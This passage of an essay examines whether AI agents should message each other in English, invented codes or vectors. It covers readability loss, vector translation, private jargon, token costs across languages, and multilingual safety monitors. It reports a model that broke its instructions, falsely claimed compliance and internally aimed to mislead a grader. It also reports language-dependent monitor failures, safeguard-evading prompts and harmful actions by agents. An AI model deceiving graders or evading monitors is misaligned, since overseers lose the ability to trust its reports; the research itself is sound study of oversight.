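At 99.9% accuracy the drift is about 2.8, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though every answer is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote people's usual mistaken reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words would no longer mean what they seem to. That is true, but the model could instead write correct reasoning that people can follow, even if they would rarely have thought of it. This also counts as drift under the theorem, so the theorem doesn't prove that a better model has to be less readable.

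Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more worrying than the theorem. When a task was new to the models, so that training could not simply bring out an ability they already had, the models drifted further under reinforcement learning than under imitation. They also cite a 2025 study in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance, so at least some of those passages were useful. If this holds generally, a readability rule would reduce performance only slightly on routine jobs such as booking rooms, and more on research at the limits of what models can do.

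### A fair test of codes against terse English

The saving from a non-human code is also the saving that agents give up by using a readable one, provided that equal effort has gone into developing both. Nobody has measured the saving under that condition. Researchers could do so by running a search like CLSR's twice, with the same models, problems and amount of computing. In one run, the agents could use any code. In the other, the software would discard every message that an outside reader could not interpret correctly, however short it was.

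The tasks should require two agents to exchange information that only one of them has, such as a hotel's prices and a customer's needs, because shortening one model's reasoning is a different problem. Some pairs should run on the same model and others on models from different makers. For identical models, a third group could exchange vectors, which would allow the first comparison of LatentMAS with terse messages. The researchers would then compare the compute used per successfully completed task, including writing, reading, steps that produce no text, extra reasoning, descriptions of the code and the repair of misunderstandings.

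Few companies would have a good reason to give up readable English if it cost 10% more per task than the best code, but competition would make a voluntary rule hard to sustain if English cost three times as much. The available evidence on text codes points towards the lower end of that range. CLSR's cards saved between 12% and 16% compared with short notes when the researchers counted the cards at a discount, and the cards were also more accurate. There is no comparable figure for vectors.

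## Can people or other models still work out what the messages mean?

A code that saves 15% of an agent's tokens may be a bad bargain if nobody outside the exchange can follow it. To measure how much harder a code is to follow, researchers can show the same message to its intended receiver and to an outsider, and ask both to pick out what it refers to. The difference between their scores is the readability loss:

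readability loss = accuracy of an informed receiver − accuracy of an outsider

If the receiver is right 90% of the time and an auditor 60% of the time, the loss is 30 percentage points. Researchers need to report both scores, because a message that neither reader understands also has a loss of zero.

### Invented words for flags and photographs

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, ran a referential game that allows this calculation. The agents ran on models that accept images as well as text. Sender and receiver saw the same ten images in different orders, the sender described one of them, and the receiver had to find it. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The images were flags, everyday photographs, or computer-drawn scenes from the CLEVR collection, which show objects such as cubes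 and cylinders. Each result is an average over 300 rounds with different sets of images, with a standard error of at most 3 percentage points.

Some senders invented words when their messages had to be very short. When GPT-4o was limited to one word of ordinary language, it invented 46% of the words it used for flags, 14% for photographs and 64% for CLEVR scenes. A reader who sees the photographs can guess what "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" mean, but "blorple", a word for a flag, gives no clue to its meaning. With a limit of two words, GPT-4o invented almost none. Qwen2-VL never invented words in this test.

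The researchers also asked GPT-4o to devise a concise language for each set of ten images. It usually produced about ten words, roughly one for each image. With ten-character descriptions, receivers that knew the language found the right flag 89% of the time, compared with 79% for English. The invented languages also did better than English on photographs, but not consistently on CLEVR scenes, where one word often had to cover several objects.

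A receiver that didn't know about the special language, and read the messages as English, did about 10 to 15 points worse than an informed one on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on CLEVR scenes. If the average loss on flags applies to ten-character messages, the uninformed receiver was right 74% to 79% of the time, about as often as a receiver given equally short English messages. On flags, then, the special language helped the informed receiver without leaving the uninformed one much worse off than it would have been with English.

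One reason may be that many of the flag words combined English ones, such as "Twinstar" for a flag with two stars. But familiar parts can also mislead outsiders, who would at least know that they didn't understand a word like "blorple". In one round, GPT-4o defined "Redcross" as a red background with a white cross, as on the Swiss flag. The outsider looked for a red cross and picked the wrong flag.

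Fifteen people also played as receivers, using flags that a program had designed. GPT-4o was the sender, and none of the people or models in this comparison had seen its word list:

| Receiver | English, up to five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 47% |
| Pixtral | 40% | 24% |
| People | 85% | 43% |

Part of the drop comes from having one word instead of five, but its size depends on the reader too. Qwen2-VL and Llama 4 Maverick understood English almost as well as GPT-4o did, but fell far behind it on the invented words. GPT-4o was reading messages from a copy of itself, so it may have guessed the meanings it would have chosen. A copy of the agents' own model might therefore make the best monitor, although it could share their faults. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models can make their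 messages harder for outsiders to follow when told to.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones are probably better at both inventing and deciphering codes, but these results don't show which ability has improved more. The outsider's task was easier than an auditor's in one way, because the outsider knew that the message referred to one of ten images. But it was harder in another, because each round had new images and new words, so the outsider could not learn the code over time the way newcomers did in GlossoGen.

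### Translating a vector by what it leads a listener to believe

A reader can guess the meaning of "Redcross" but not of a page of numbers. Andreas and colleagues developed a way to translate the vectors that their simulated cars exchanged. Translation systems usually learn from texts that exist in both languages. No such texts existed for the cars' vectors, so the researchers recorded people playing the same driving game and collected over 2,000 messages from close to 400 games. They treated two messages as having the same meaning if both led a listener to the same beliefs about the world.

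Suppose one car is in situation xₐ and sends the message z, while the other is in situation x_b. The second car can combine the message with what it sees to work out how likely each possible situation of the first car is:

β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b)

To judge a human phrase z′ as a translation of z, the program compares the beliefs that the two produce:

q(z, z′) = average of D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))

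D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the beliefs are identical. The average covers situations where the messages are likely to occur. The program calculates q for every phrase on a list taken from the human games and chooses the one with the lowest q.

As an invented example, say that a vector leads the listener to give an 80% chance that the other car is approaching the intersection, 10% that it is inside and 10% that it has left. The phrase "going in" would produce beliefs of 70%, 20% and 10%, and "all clear" would produce 10%, 10% and 80%. Their scores are

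going in: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.04

all clear: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.46

so the program would choose "going in".

Andreas and colleagues considered choosing translations that lead the listener to the same action, instead of the same belief, but noticed that a false translation can also produce the right action. In their example, a language has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides of a shape, and the listener must pull a lever that depends on the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever but gives it a false idea of the shape. A supervisor needs the true translation, though the false one may be acceptable if the only aim is to complete the task.

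They also proved a limit on how much a translation that preserves beliefs can reduce performance. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a score of at most D means that a rational listener loses at most √(2D) of reward on average. This guarantee is loose, because the loss could still be as much as 0.28 with a score of 0.04, and there is no guarantee above 0.5.

The method worked well on colours, where a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's own descriptions. The driving game was much harder. There, the listener had to work out from a message which of two situations the speaker was in:

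| Message and listener | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original vector, machine listener | 85% |
| Human message, simulated human listener | 77% |
| Translated vector, simulated human listener | 57% |
| Random phrase, simulated human listener | 50% |

Translation reduced the readability loss to 28 points, compared with 35 for random phrases. The simulated listener agreed with real people only 77% of the time in this game, so the figures could differ for actual supervisors.

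Measuring only whether the cars finished their trips would have hidden most of this problem. The completion rate was 67% when a machine-driven car received people's messages through the translator, 64% when the translations were random, and only 71% when two machines used their own vectors. A team can complete most of its tasks with messages it barely understands, so success at the task is weak evidence that a translation is accurate.

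The translator can also only choose from phrases that people have already used. If a vector has no human equivalent, the supervisor sees the nearest phrase and gets no warning unless the software also displays the score. To calculate the beliefs, the software also needs a list of the possible situations and how likely each one is. Researchers can provide this for two cars at an intersection, but hardly for two agents negotiating a lease.

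### Tools that describe a vector in their own words

Newer tools write a description instead of choosing from a list. The best documented is the natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes a vector from a middle or late layer and describes it in English. The reconstructor estimates the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate close to the original vector.

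The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average of all the vectors. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The numerator of this fraction is the same squared distance that Zhou and colleagues used in their theoretical argument that language loses information, but here it is measured. Descriptions of up to about 500 tokens missed 20% to 40% of the variation in vectors that each belong to a single token. Nobody knows how much of the missing part would matter to another agent or to a supervisor.

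The training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor for reproducing the vector accurately, not for describing it faithfully in English, so they could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on readable summaries and penalising them for moving too far from ordinary writing. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' meaning.

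This check doesn't show that the descriptions are true, and many of their details were false. One description of a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty named a historical source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general subject were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An auditor could therefore trust a claim that a message is about payments more than a claim about the exact amount.

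The researchers also tested whether descriptions reflected something the model used. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description suggested that it planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's vector. The edit worked about half the time, and when it did, the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

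In another case, an early version of the model replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

Other researchers are less confident about the method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) questions whether a description that identifies a vector also explains it. A label can distinguish a file from every other file without summarising its contents. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in its experiments the plausibility of initially plausible descriptions fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. It calls descriptions "plausible" rather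 than "true" because nobody has an independent record of what a vector means. A description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is probably wrong, though not certainly.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a narrower approach, ranking candidate concepts by how well they fit a vector. One of its checks keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in a different vector. If the ranking doesn't change, it isn't based on the vector. A company could test a translator of agents' messages the same way, by giving it vectors from unrelated conversations.

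Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied vectors inside one model, not messages between agents. Their method could still help people oversee agents that write in English, because it can reveal what an agent leaves out. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers found that the model had used macros in a program against its instructions, then added a line to the program stating that it had used none. The description of its vectors referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its written output.

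The compute required would limit the use of such tools on vector messages. The silent steps in LatentMAS can produce 240 vectors per problem. If each description takes about 500 tokens, describing them all would take 120,000 tokens. On the school mathematics problems, LatentMAS saved about 2,440 tokens per problem compared with agents that used text, even after counting the silent steps. If a token takes about the same compute in both cases, describing every vector in just 2% of the problems would use up almost all of that saving. To preserve more of it, a supervisor would have to check fewer problems or only a few vectors from each. LatentMAS also passes on stored results from every layer, and a tool trained on one layer would not cover them.

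### Plain words with private meanings

Tools that turn vectors into English can't help with messages that are already in English but mean something different to the agents. Baronchelli and his colleagues tracked newly coined names in 2,557,395 messages to study how such meanings spread. The messages came from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and Moltbook.

Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Shorter names did better in the towns and on Moltbook. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed, so a sudden increase in naming might be a useful warning for a supervisor.

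The messages are easier to follow because few names catch on, and many of those that do refer to things with their own records. Agents in the towns built 50 tools that other agents could call by name, and Baronchelli reports that 29 of these had at least eight users among the ten agents in a town. A reader who doesn't recognise a tool's name can look at its code. Learning the names can also stay useful for a long time, since about half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first fortnight reappeared in April or later.

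The code is especially important for interpreting a name such as CLEAN_NULL, a result that one agent built into a grading tool. Suppose the tool returned CLEAN_NULL after a single test, while a supervisor assumed that it required three. The agent and the supervisor would agree that the name means a proper test found no effect, but without reading the code, the supervisor would overestimate the evidence.

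Ordinary words can acquire private meanings even more easily. In one experiment by Baronchelli and his colleagues, agents in groups of ten played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen models called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about colour. The researchers then repeated the game with 20 new groups. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups, even after the researchers had matched the groups' objects to maximise agreement.

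The 47-point gap measures which words agents chose, not whether they understood them, so it is not strictly a loss of readability. But it shows that knowing English would be little help. An outsider could learn nothing about the object from the word "red", and an agent that had learned the word in one group would often have been wrong in another. Even within a group, two agents chose different words more than a third of the time, so some of the confusion was among the agents themselves.

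Private meanings also cause problems for software that searches messages for suspicious words. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) analysed 1,568 posts by trading agents, using text patterns to find, among other things, claims of independent verification. The researchers had to refine their patterns after reading samples, because the models used the word "independent" for three different purposes and a search for that word alone would have counted uses unrelated to verification.

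The explanation of a term may also be hard to find. According to Baronchelli, agents in the simulated towns soon used expressions such as "cold hands" (independent reviewers) without explaining them. A company that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum EU law sets for high-risk systems, could lose the only definition of a term its agents still use.

Baronchelli advises reading agents' words alongside their actions. Andreas and colleagues' idea offers a systematic way to do this. An auditor could give some copies of the receiving agent a message containing "clean null", and other copies the same message with the phrase spelled out as "a proper test found no effect". If the two sets of copies behave differently, the auditor's interpretation is wrong or incomplete. The copies would need the original agent's memory, because a fresh copy would not have learned the local meaning.

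### What a published dictionary would fix

A designed language would come with a dictionary, which agents' private terms usually lack. Carmeli and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a dictionary would help. The informed receiver, which had an explanation of the sender's words, outscored the outsider, which had none, by about 10 to 15 points on flags and 30 to 40 on CLEVR scenes. A dictionary would help most with words that readers can't guess.

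It would also correct the misunderstanding about "Redcross", but only if the reader looked the word up. Jeong and colleagues found that models translate a language better when it borrows words from human languages, but readers have less reason to check the definition of a familiar word. Software could avoid this problem by automatically displaying the official definition next to each technical term.

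Agents would also need to apply the definitions in the same way. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) studies agents that must learn from examples what researchers' artificial words refer to. In its experiments with several agents, they must also reach agreement with each other. A hotel language would have the same problem. Its dictionary might define a "quiet room" as one without regular noise at night. The definition could include examples, but not every case that agents will meet, so two agents could still disagree about a room above a restaurant that closes at eleven.

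A language that agents develop themselves can still have something like a dictionary. The Chinese news report *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张佳欣, 2026) describes a study by researchers in Brussels and Namur, whose agents invented words for data such as the chemical properties of wines and measurements of distant planets. The method worked on 37 data sets. Each word corresponds to a prototype, a typical example of the concept, which people can trace back to the underlying measurements. If agents changed a word's meaning, the prototype would presumably change with it. Tracing meaning this way is easier for wine than for a term such as "clean null", whose meaning depends on what counts as a proper test.

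A printed definition does not update itself in this way. English already has dictionaries, and they did not stop agents from giving "clean null" or "red" a local meaning. Once agents use a word differently from its definition, the dictionary can even make matters worse by giving the reader confidence in the wrong meaning. Suppose that 2% of the words in agents' messages have shifted, and that the shifted words are scattered at random. The chance that a message of 20 words contains at least one is

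1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

so a small change in the vocabulary could affect a third of the messages. Many of the errors would be harmless, but the reader would not know which ones.

Dated editions would solve part of this problem. An auditor investigating a payment from March could use the dictionary that applied then. But somebody has to notice a change before adding it to a new edition, and the agents may not report it.

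A company could detect unreported changes by regularly measuring the readability loss with two outside readers, one with only the dictionary and one with the agents' recent messages as well. Both would predict what the receiving agent would do next. Suppose a copy of the receiving agent is right 95% of the time, the reader with recent messages 92% and the reader with only the dictionary 80%. The loss for the dictionary reader is 15 points, and recent messages recover 12 of them. Some of those 12 points may come from background facts, such as which rooms are full, so the company should give both readers the same facts about the task. If the gap between the two readers still grows from month to month, the dictionary is probably falling behind the agents' usage.

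The company could then change the definition or tell the agents to return to the old one. Changing the definition is easier for the agents but lets them rewrite the language that others use to supervise them. Insisting on the old definition could cause mistakes if only some agents comply, because the same word would then have two meanings in one conversation. For a term that controls payments or deletions, retiring the word and introducing two new ones would be safer, because nobody could then mistake an old message for a new one.

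## What a common machine language would do for speakers of different languages

A dictionary of agents' terms has to define them in some human language, and the first edition would probably be in English. A hotel clerk who speaks only Odia, a language of eastern India, would have to wait for a translation. Wang and Wen list fairness among the benefits of a designed language, which would at least be nobody's mother tongue. Whether that makes it fairer depends on what speakers of languages other than English lose now, and how much of that loss would remain if agents stopped using English.

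### What the same message costs in different languages

Developers usually build a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, from mostly English text. It may therefore split a word in Odia into many tokens, and because AI companies charge by the token, the same message costs more in Odia than in English.

In 2023 Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English, and Ahia and colleagues showed that speakers of these languages paid more and often got worse results. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) repeated the measurement with the tokenizers of 2026, using news articles that professionals had translated from English. French took 31% to 58% more tokens than English, depending on the tokenizer, and the median language took 69% to 115% more. Simplified Chinese ranged from 5% fewer to 40% more. Khmer took 2.4 times as many tokens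 as English with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 times as many with Mistral's tokenizer. Some of the difference comes from the length of the text rather than the tokenizers, since the French articles had 18% more characters than the English ones.

Newer tokenizers have made the gap with English much smaller for some languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that Hindi took 4.8 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.6 times as many with the one OpenAI introduced for GPT-4o and still used for GPT-5. The ratio for Odia fell from 12.5 to 5.0, but the ratio for Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, rose from 12.8 to 13.7. With a tokenizer from Sarvam, an Indian company, the ratio was at most 2.5 for every Indian language tested.

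Using the Latin alphabet doesn't solve the problem. Yoruba uses it, yet *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that it was the most expensive language in its sample on GPT-4o. Languages in other scripts can fare much worse. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that Amharic takes 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokenizer. The gap for a whole message is probably smaller, because one Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English.

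Suppose one agent writes a message that takes 100 tokens in English, and another agent reads it. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens that GPT-5 wrote and $1.25 per million that it read. With Arimbur and colleagues' ratios, a million such messages would cost:

| Language | Tokens per message | Writing | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | $1,000 | $125 | $1,125 |
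| Hindi | 157 | $1,570 | $196 | $1,766 |
| Odia | 501 | $5,010 | $626 | $5,636 |

A single message therefore costs about 0.11 cents in English, 0.18 in Hindi and 0.56 in Odia. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the language does. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a support service with 100,000 chats a month would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia on GPT-4o, but only about 5,100 in Odia on Sarvam's largest model. They did not compare the quality of the models' answers.

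Long tasks widen the gap, because many systems send the model the whole conversation again at every turn. Google charged twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once the input passed 200,000 tokens. In a simulation by Serval, an agent working in French reached that point at turn 29 and one working in English at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

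### How much a common language would save

Agents don't have to write to each other in the user's language. A translator could turn an Odia request into a common language, the agents could work in that, and the translator could turn the answer back into Odia. This adds two texts in the common language that a model has to write and another has to read, one for the request and one for the answer. If all the texts are equally long, the extra cost equals that of two messages. Let P be the number of tokens the user's language needs for each token of the common language. Each message between the agents then saves P − 1 times the cost of a message in the common language, so translation pays off when the number of messages, k, satisfies

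k > 2 / (P − 1)

If the common language is as compact as English, this takes one message for Odia, four for Hindi and six for French on GPT-5's tokenizer. The common language would make a six-message hotel booking much cheaper for an Odia speaker, but only slightly cheaper for a French speaker.

However, using English as the common language would provide all of these savings. A designed language would save more only if its messages were shorter than English ones, and English speakers would gain from that too. It also wouldn't reduce what an Odia speaker pays for the request and the answer, which would still be in Odia.

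A better tokenizer would reduce the extra tokens that languages other than English need. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of French and English. With no French in the sample, French text took about 82% more tokens than English, and with 25% French it took 17% more. Raising the French share from 25% to 75% cut the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. One tokenizer for a hundred languages would involve harder compromises, but Sarvam's results show how much developers can gain without inventing a language.

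### What models share across languages

Some researchers think models already have a common language inside them. In 2016 Google's translation system translated between pairs of languages for which it had seen no examples. In *Building A Unified AI-centric Language System*, Wang and Wen recount that this seemed to show the system had formed an internal "interlingua", a representation shared by several languages. They take this as a sign that a language suited to machines is feasible. But Google's interlingua consisted of vectors inside one network, so agents could not write it down and another company's model could not read it.

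In 2024 Wendler and colleagues found a bias towards English in Llama 2, whose training text was 89% English. They used a method called the logit lens, which uses a vector from a middle layer to score tokens as if that layer were the last. When Llama 2 translated from French to Chinese, the English word scored higher than the Chinese word in the middle layers but lower in the later ones.

Newer work makes this harder to interpret. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with two other methods on up to 12 models. One of the other methods measures how closely a vector resembles the model's typical vectors for each language, rather than what text it would produce. It detected much less English than the logit lens in the same layers. A vector can resemble the model's typical Turkish vectors and still produce an English word, so both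 methods may be accurate measures of different properties. The pull towards English also depends on the model. In the paper's translation tests, it was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

According to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), Llama 3 represents different languages separately in its early layers and more similarly towards the middle, though Japanese and Korean remain partly separate. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) notes that models adapted to Japanese favour Japanese rather than English in their middle layers. This bias towards one language seems to come from the training text and not from anything special about English.

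A model trained mostly on a designed language would therefore probably favour that language internally. But the cheapest way to produce the training text would be to translate existing text, much of which is in English. The model might then use neutral words for concepts and assumptions that came from English.

English also has an advantage because models have been trained on so much of it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gave models reasoning that was originally in Swahili or Telugu, and found that they usually answered more accurately when it was translated into English. A designed language would begin with less text than Swahili has, so models would need a lot of training in it before they could reason in it as well as in English.

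### The arithmetic of a pivot

Direct translation among n languages needs n(n − 1) translation directions, but translating through a new pivot language needs only 2n. For 100 languages, that means 200 directions instead of 9,900. If one of the 100, such as English, serves as the pivot, the number is 2(n − 1), or 198, which gives it a very slight advantage over a new language.

These numbers mattered more when engineers wrote a separate program for each direction. One language model can now attempt all 9,900, but people still have to find out which ones it does well. To be sure their agents could deal with everybody else's, Odia speakers would have to check 198 directions without a pivot, but only two with one. They could also put all their money and expertise into those two, and an improvement would help them deal with speakers of all 99 other languages.

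This is a good argument for a pivot, and English again provides most of the benefit. Many people speak both Odia and English and can judge a translation between them. A new language would have no speakers at first, so its designers would have to train bilingual checkers or trust models to check each other.

### What gets lost on the way through

*Translating the Translator* (Agrawal, Feng and Leung, 2026) tested the effect of making two agents communicate through English. One agent read a passage and extracted facts, and the other used them to answer a question. In one version, both worked in the language of the passage. In the other, the first agent translated the facts into English, the second answered in English, and a third translated the answer back. The table shows the results for 300 questions in each language.

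| Language | Exactly right, same language throughout | Exactly right, through English | Loss when partly right answers earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.3% | 42.3% | 11.3 points |
| Arabic | 43.0% | 26.3% | 16.8 points |
| Chinese | 51.0% | 23.3% | 18.1 points |
| Hindi | 44.3% | 13.7% | 27.9 points |

These losses probably overstate the problem for current systems. All the agents ran on Aya-23-8B, a small model from 2024 that also did the translating. The correct answers were phrases from the passage, so agents that stayed in one language could copy them, while the others had to reproduce the same words after two translations. Agrawal and colleagues also can't tell whether Hindi did worst because it is unlike English or because the model was trained on less Hindi. Still, the losses differed greatly between languages, and a pivot would have to avoid that to be fair.

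A new pivot could have the same problem. Suppose a translator preserves the meaning of 99% of messages between the pivot and French or German, but only 85% between the pivot and Odia or Santali. If errors are independent, a message from a French speaker to a German speaker keeps its meaning through both steps with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%. From French to Odia the figure is 84%, and from Odia to Santali it is 72%. Direct translation between Odia and Santali might be even worse, since there are few examples to learn from, so the pivot could still be the best choice. But even with a neutral pivot, speakers of the two smaller languages would get the least reliable service.

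Evidence on more capable agents somewhat supports working in English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on tasks with simulated email, calendars and other apps, in English and ten other languages. All seven did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest gaps, at about nine points. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agents themselves, 35% to faults in translating the test and 10% to the software that marked it. If the agents' own weakness accounts for most of the gap, translating a request into English could improve results more than translation errors harm them, at least for languages that the translator handles well.

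Translation also removes distinctions that the target language doesn't make. In the same study, agents working in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian sometimes did more than the user wanted because the translated request no longer had articles and plural endings. For example, "Cancel the booking" and "cancel the bookings" can be the same sentence in Chinese, and an agent that guesses wrong may cancel a whole group's rooms.

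English loses distinctions too. Indonesian uses *kita* for a "we" that includes the person addressed and *kami* for one that does not. If a hotel writes in Indonesian that "we" will pay for breakfast, a guest who reads the original knows whether she has to contribute, but she could not tell from an English translation. A designed pivot could mark this difference, along with number, politeness and everything else that some language marks. Messages would then be longer, and a translator working from English would have to guess which "we" the writer meant.

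The same difficulty limits what a designed language could do about gender bias, one of Wang and Wen's main concerns. Even if the pivot had a single word for a nurse of either sex, a translator working into Spanish would normally have to choose between *enfermera* and *enfermero*. If the pivot doesn't record the nurse's sex, the translator is likely to pick the more common word, which would bring the bias back in the last step.

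Designers also have to choose between neutral words and words that models handle well. Wang and Wen concede that Esperanto's vocabulary has Western biases, but borrowed words made constructed languages easier for models in Jeong and colleagues' tests. A wholly invented vocabulary would be equally strange to everyone and harder for models. Taking roots from many language families might be a compromise, but each speaker would recognise only a few of the roots, and nobody has measured how well models would handle such a mix.

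### Who could audit a log in a language nobody speaks

When agents write in English, auditors who know English can read their messages directly, while others need a translation or have to learn English. If agents used a new language, English speakers would lose this advantage. They could learn the language, as people learn Esperanto, but few are likely to do so just to read routine messages such as hotel bookings, so nearly all auditors would depend on a translator.

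That equality would be limited. A translator would probably work better into English than into Odia, because there is more English text to train it on, so an auditor in London would still see a more accurate version of the log than one in Odisha. The auditor in Odisha could also no longer ask a colleague who knows English to check a doubtful passage in the original, as she can today. Because nobody would speak the agents' language, she could only ask for another machine translation, perhaps from the company whose agents she is auditing. An official with a legal duty to oversee the agents would have the same problem.

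The effects would be better if the designers published the grammar and dictionary, and if several independent organisations built translators. Auditors could then compare two translations and investigate where they differ. The organisation that maintained the dictionary would still have considerable power, because it could change what every auditor believed the log meant by changing a definition.

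Researchers disagree about which language makes an AI system's reasoning readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility as zero whenever a model reasons in a different language from the user's prompt, even if it switches to English, but acknowledges that this may be too strict. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats English reasoning as a defect in a model meant for Greek users. The original model failed to reason in Greek on 72% of the questions when instructed to. After training on suitable examples, it reasoned in Greek even when told to use English. By this standard, agents should keep logs in the user's language, and a common machine language would be no better than English.

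### Monitors and safety training outside English

The monitoring models that do most of the reading don't work equally well in every language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 monitors that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the rest of the log, including the agent's actions, unchanged. Any change in a monitor's verdict therefore came from the language of the request or from random variation, which they measured separately.

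Among the nine smallest monitors, translation into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts beyond this random variation, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%. The share of attacks that one of them, Nemotron Nano 9B, caught fell by 7.4 percentage points when the request was in Amharic. Monitors built specially for agents were the most sensitive to translation. One of them blocked 92% of the agent's steps, instead of 12%, when a single request was in Turkish. The most capable models changed by about a percentage point at most. One of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was apparently judging the actions alone, since it gave the same verdicts when it saw no request.

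The extra changes occurred mostly where the agent's notes repeated the request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the monitors were reacting to the mismatch between the two languages. Any pivot would create this mismatch in almost every log, because the user would write in one language and the agents in another. English speakers would avoid it if the pivot were English. A designed language would treat all speakers equally, but it would make monitoring harder for more people. Developers could probably reduce the effect by training monitors on mixed-language logs.

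Language can also affect whether agents carry out harmful requests. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace tasks, such as filtering out female job applicants, in five languages. When instructed to behave ethically, 14 of the 30 models did more harm in Hindi than in English, four did less and twelve did the same. Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions in 1% of English cases and 40% of Hindi ones. The effect varied by language, however, and removing the ethical instructions had a larger effect, raising the overall rate of harmful actions from 2.8% to 13.6%. The researchers wrote the tasks in Portuguese and had a model translate them, without systematic checks by bilingual speakers, so some differences may come from the translations.

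Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), however, found that some models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, they tried prompts designed to get around models' safeguards in ten languages. Of 61 configurations of models from five companies, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 versions of Grok and all four of DeepSeek. The researchers checked whether Grok only seemed safer in the other languages because it failed to understand them, and found that this explained very little of the difference. GPT and Claude models tended to be safer in English. The safest language therefore depends partly on how a company trained its model.

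The models that judge such tests can be unreliable too. In an exercise by government safety institutes, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful details. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that reported no separate figures for each language and never compared the judge's Arabic verdicts with a person's. *BabelJudge* (2026) recommends testing a judge in each language and using a stronger model or people where it does badly.

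A common language could simplify all this, because developers would have to train and test monitors thoroughly in only one language. English already offers that advantage. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers for African languages, and every family of models scored highest in English. A designed language would start with no monitors and no record of attacks. Models can learn to translate a constructed language with little training, but nobody has tested whether their caution about harmful requests carries over as easily.

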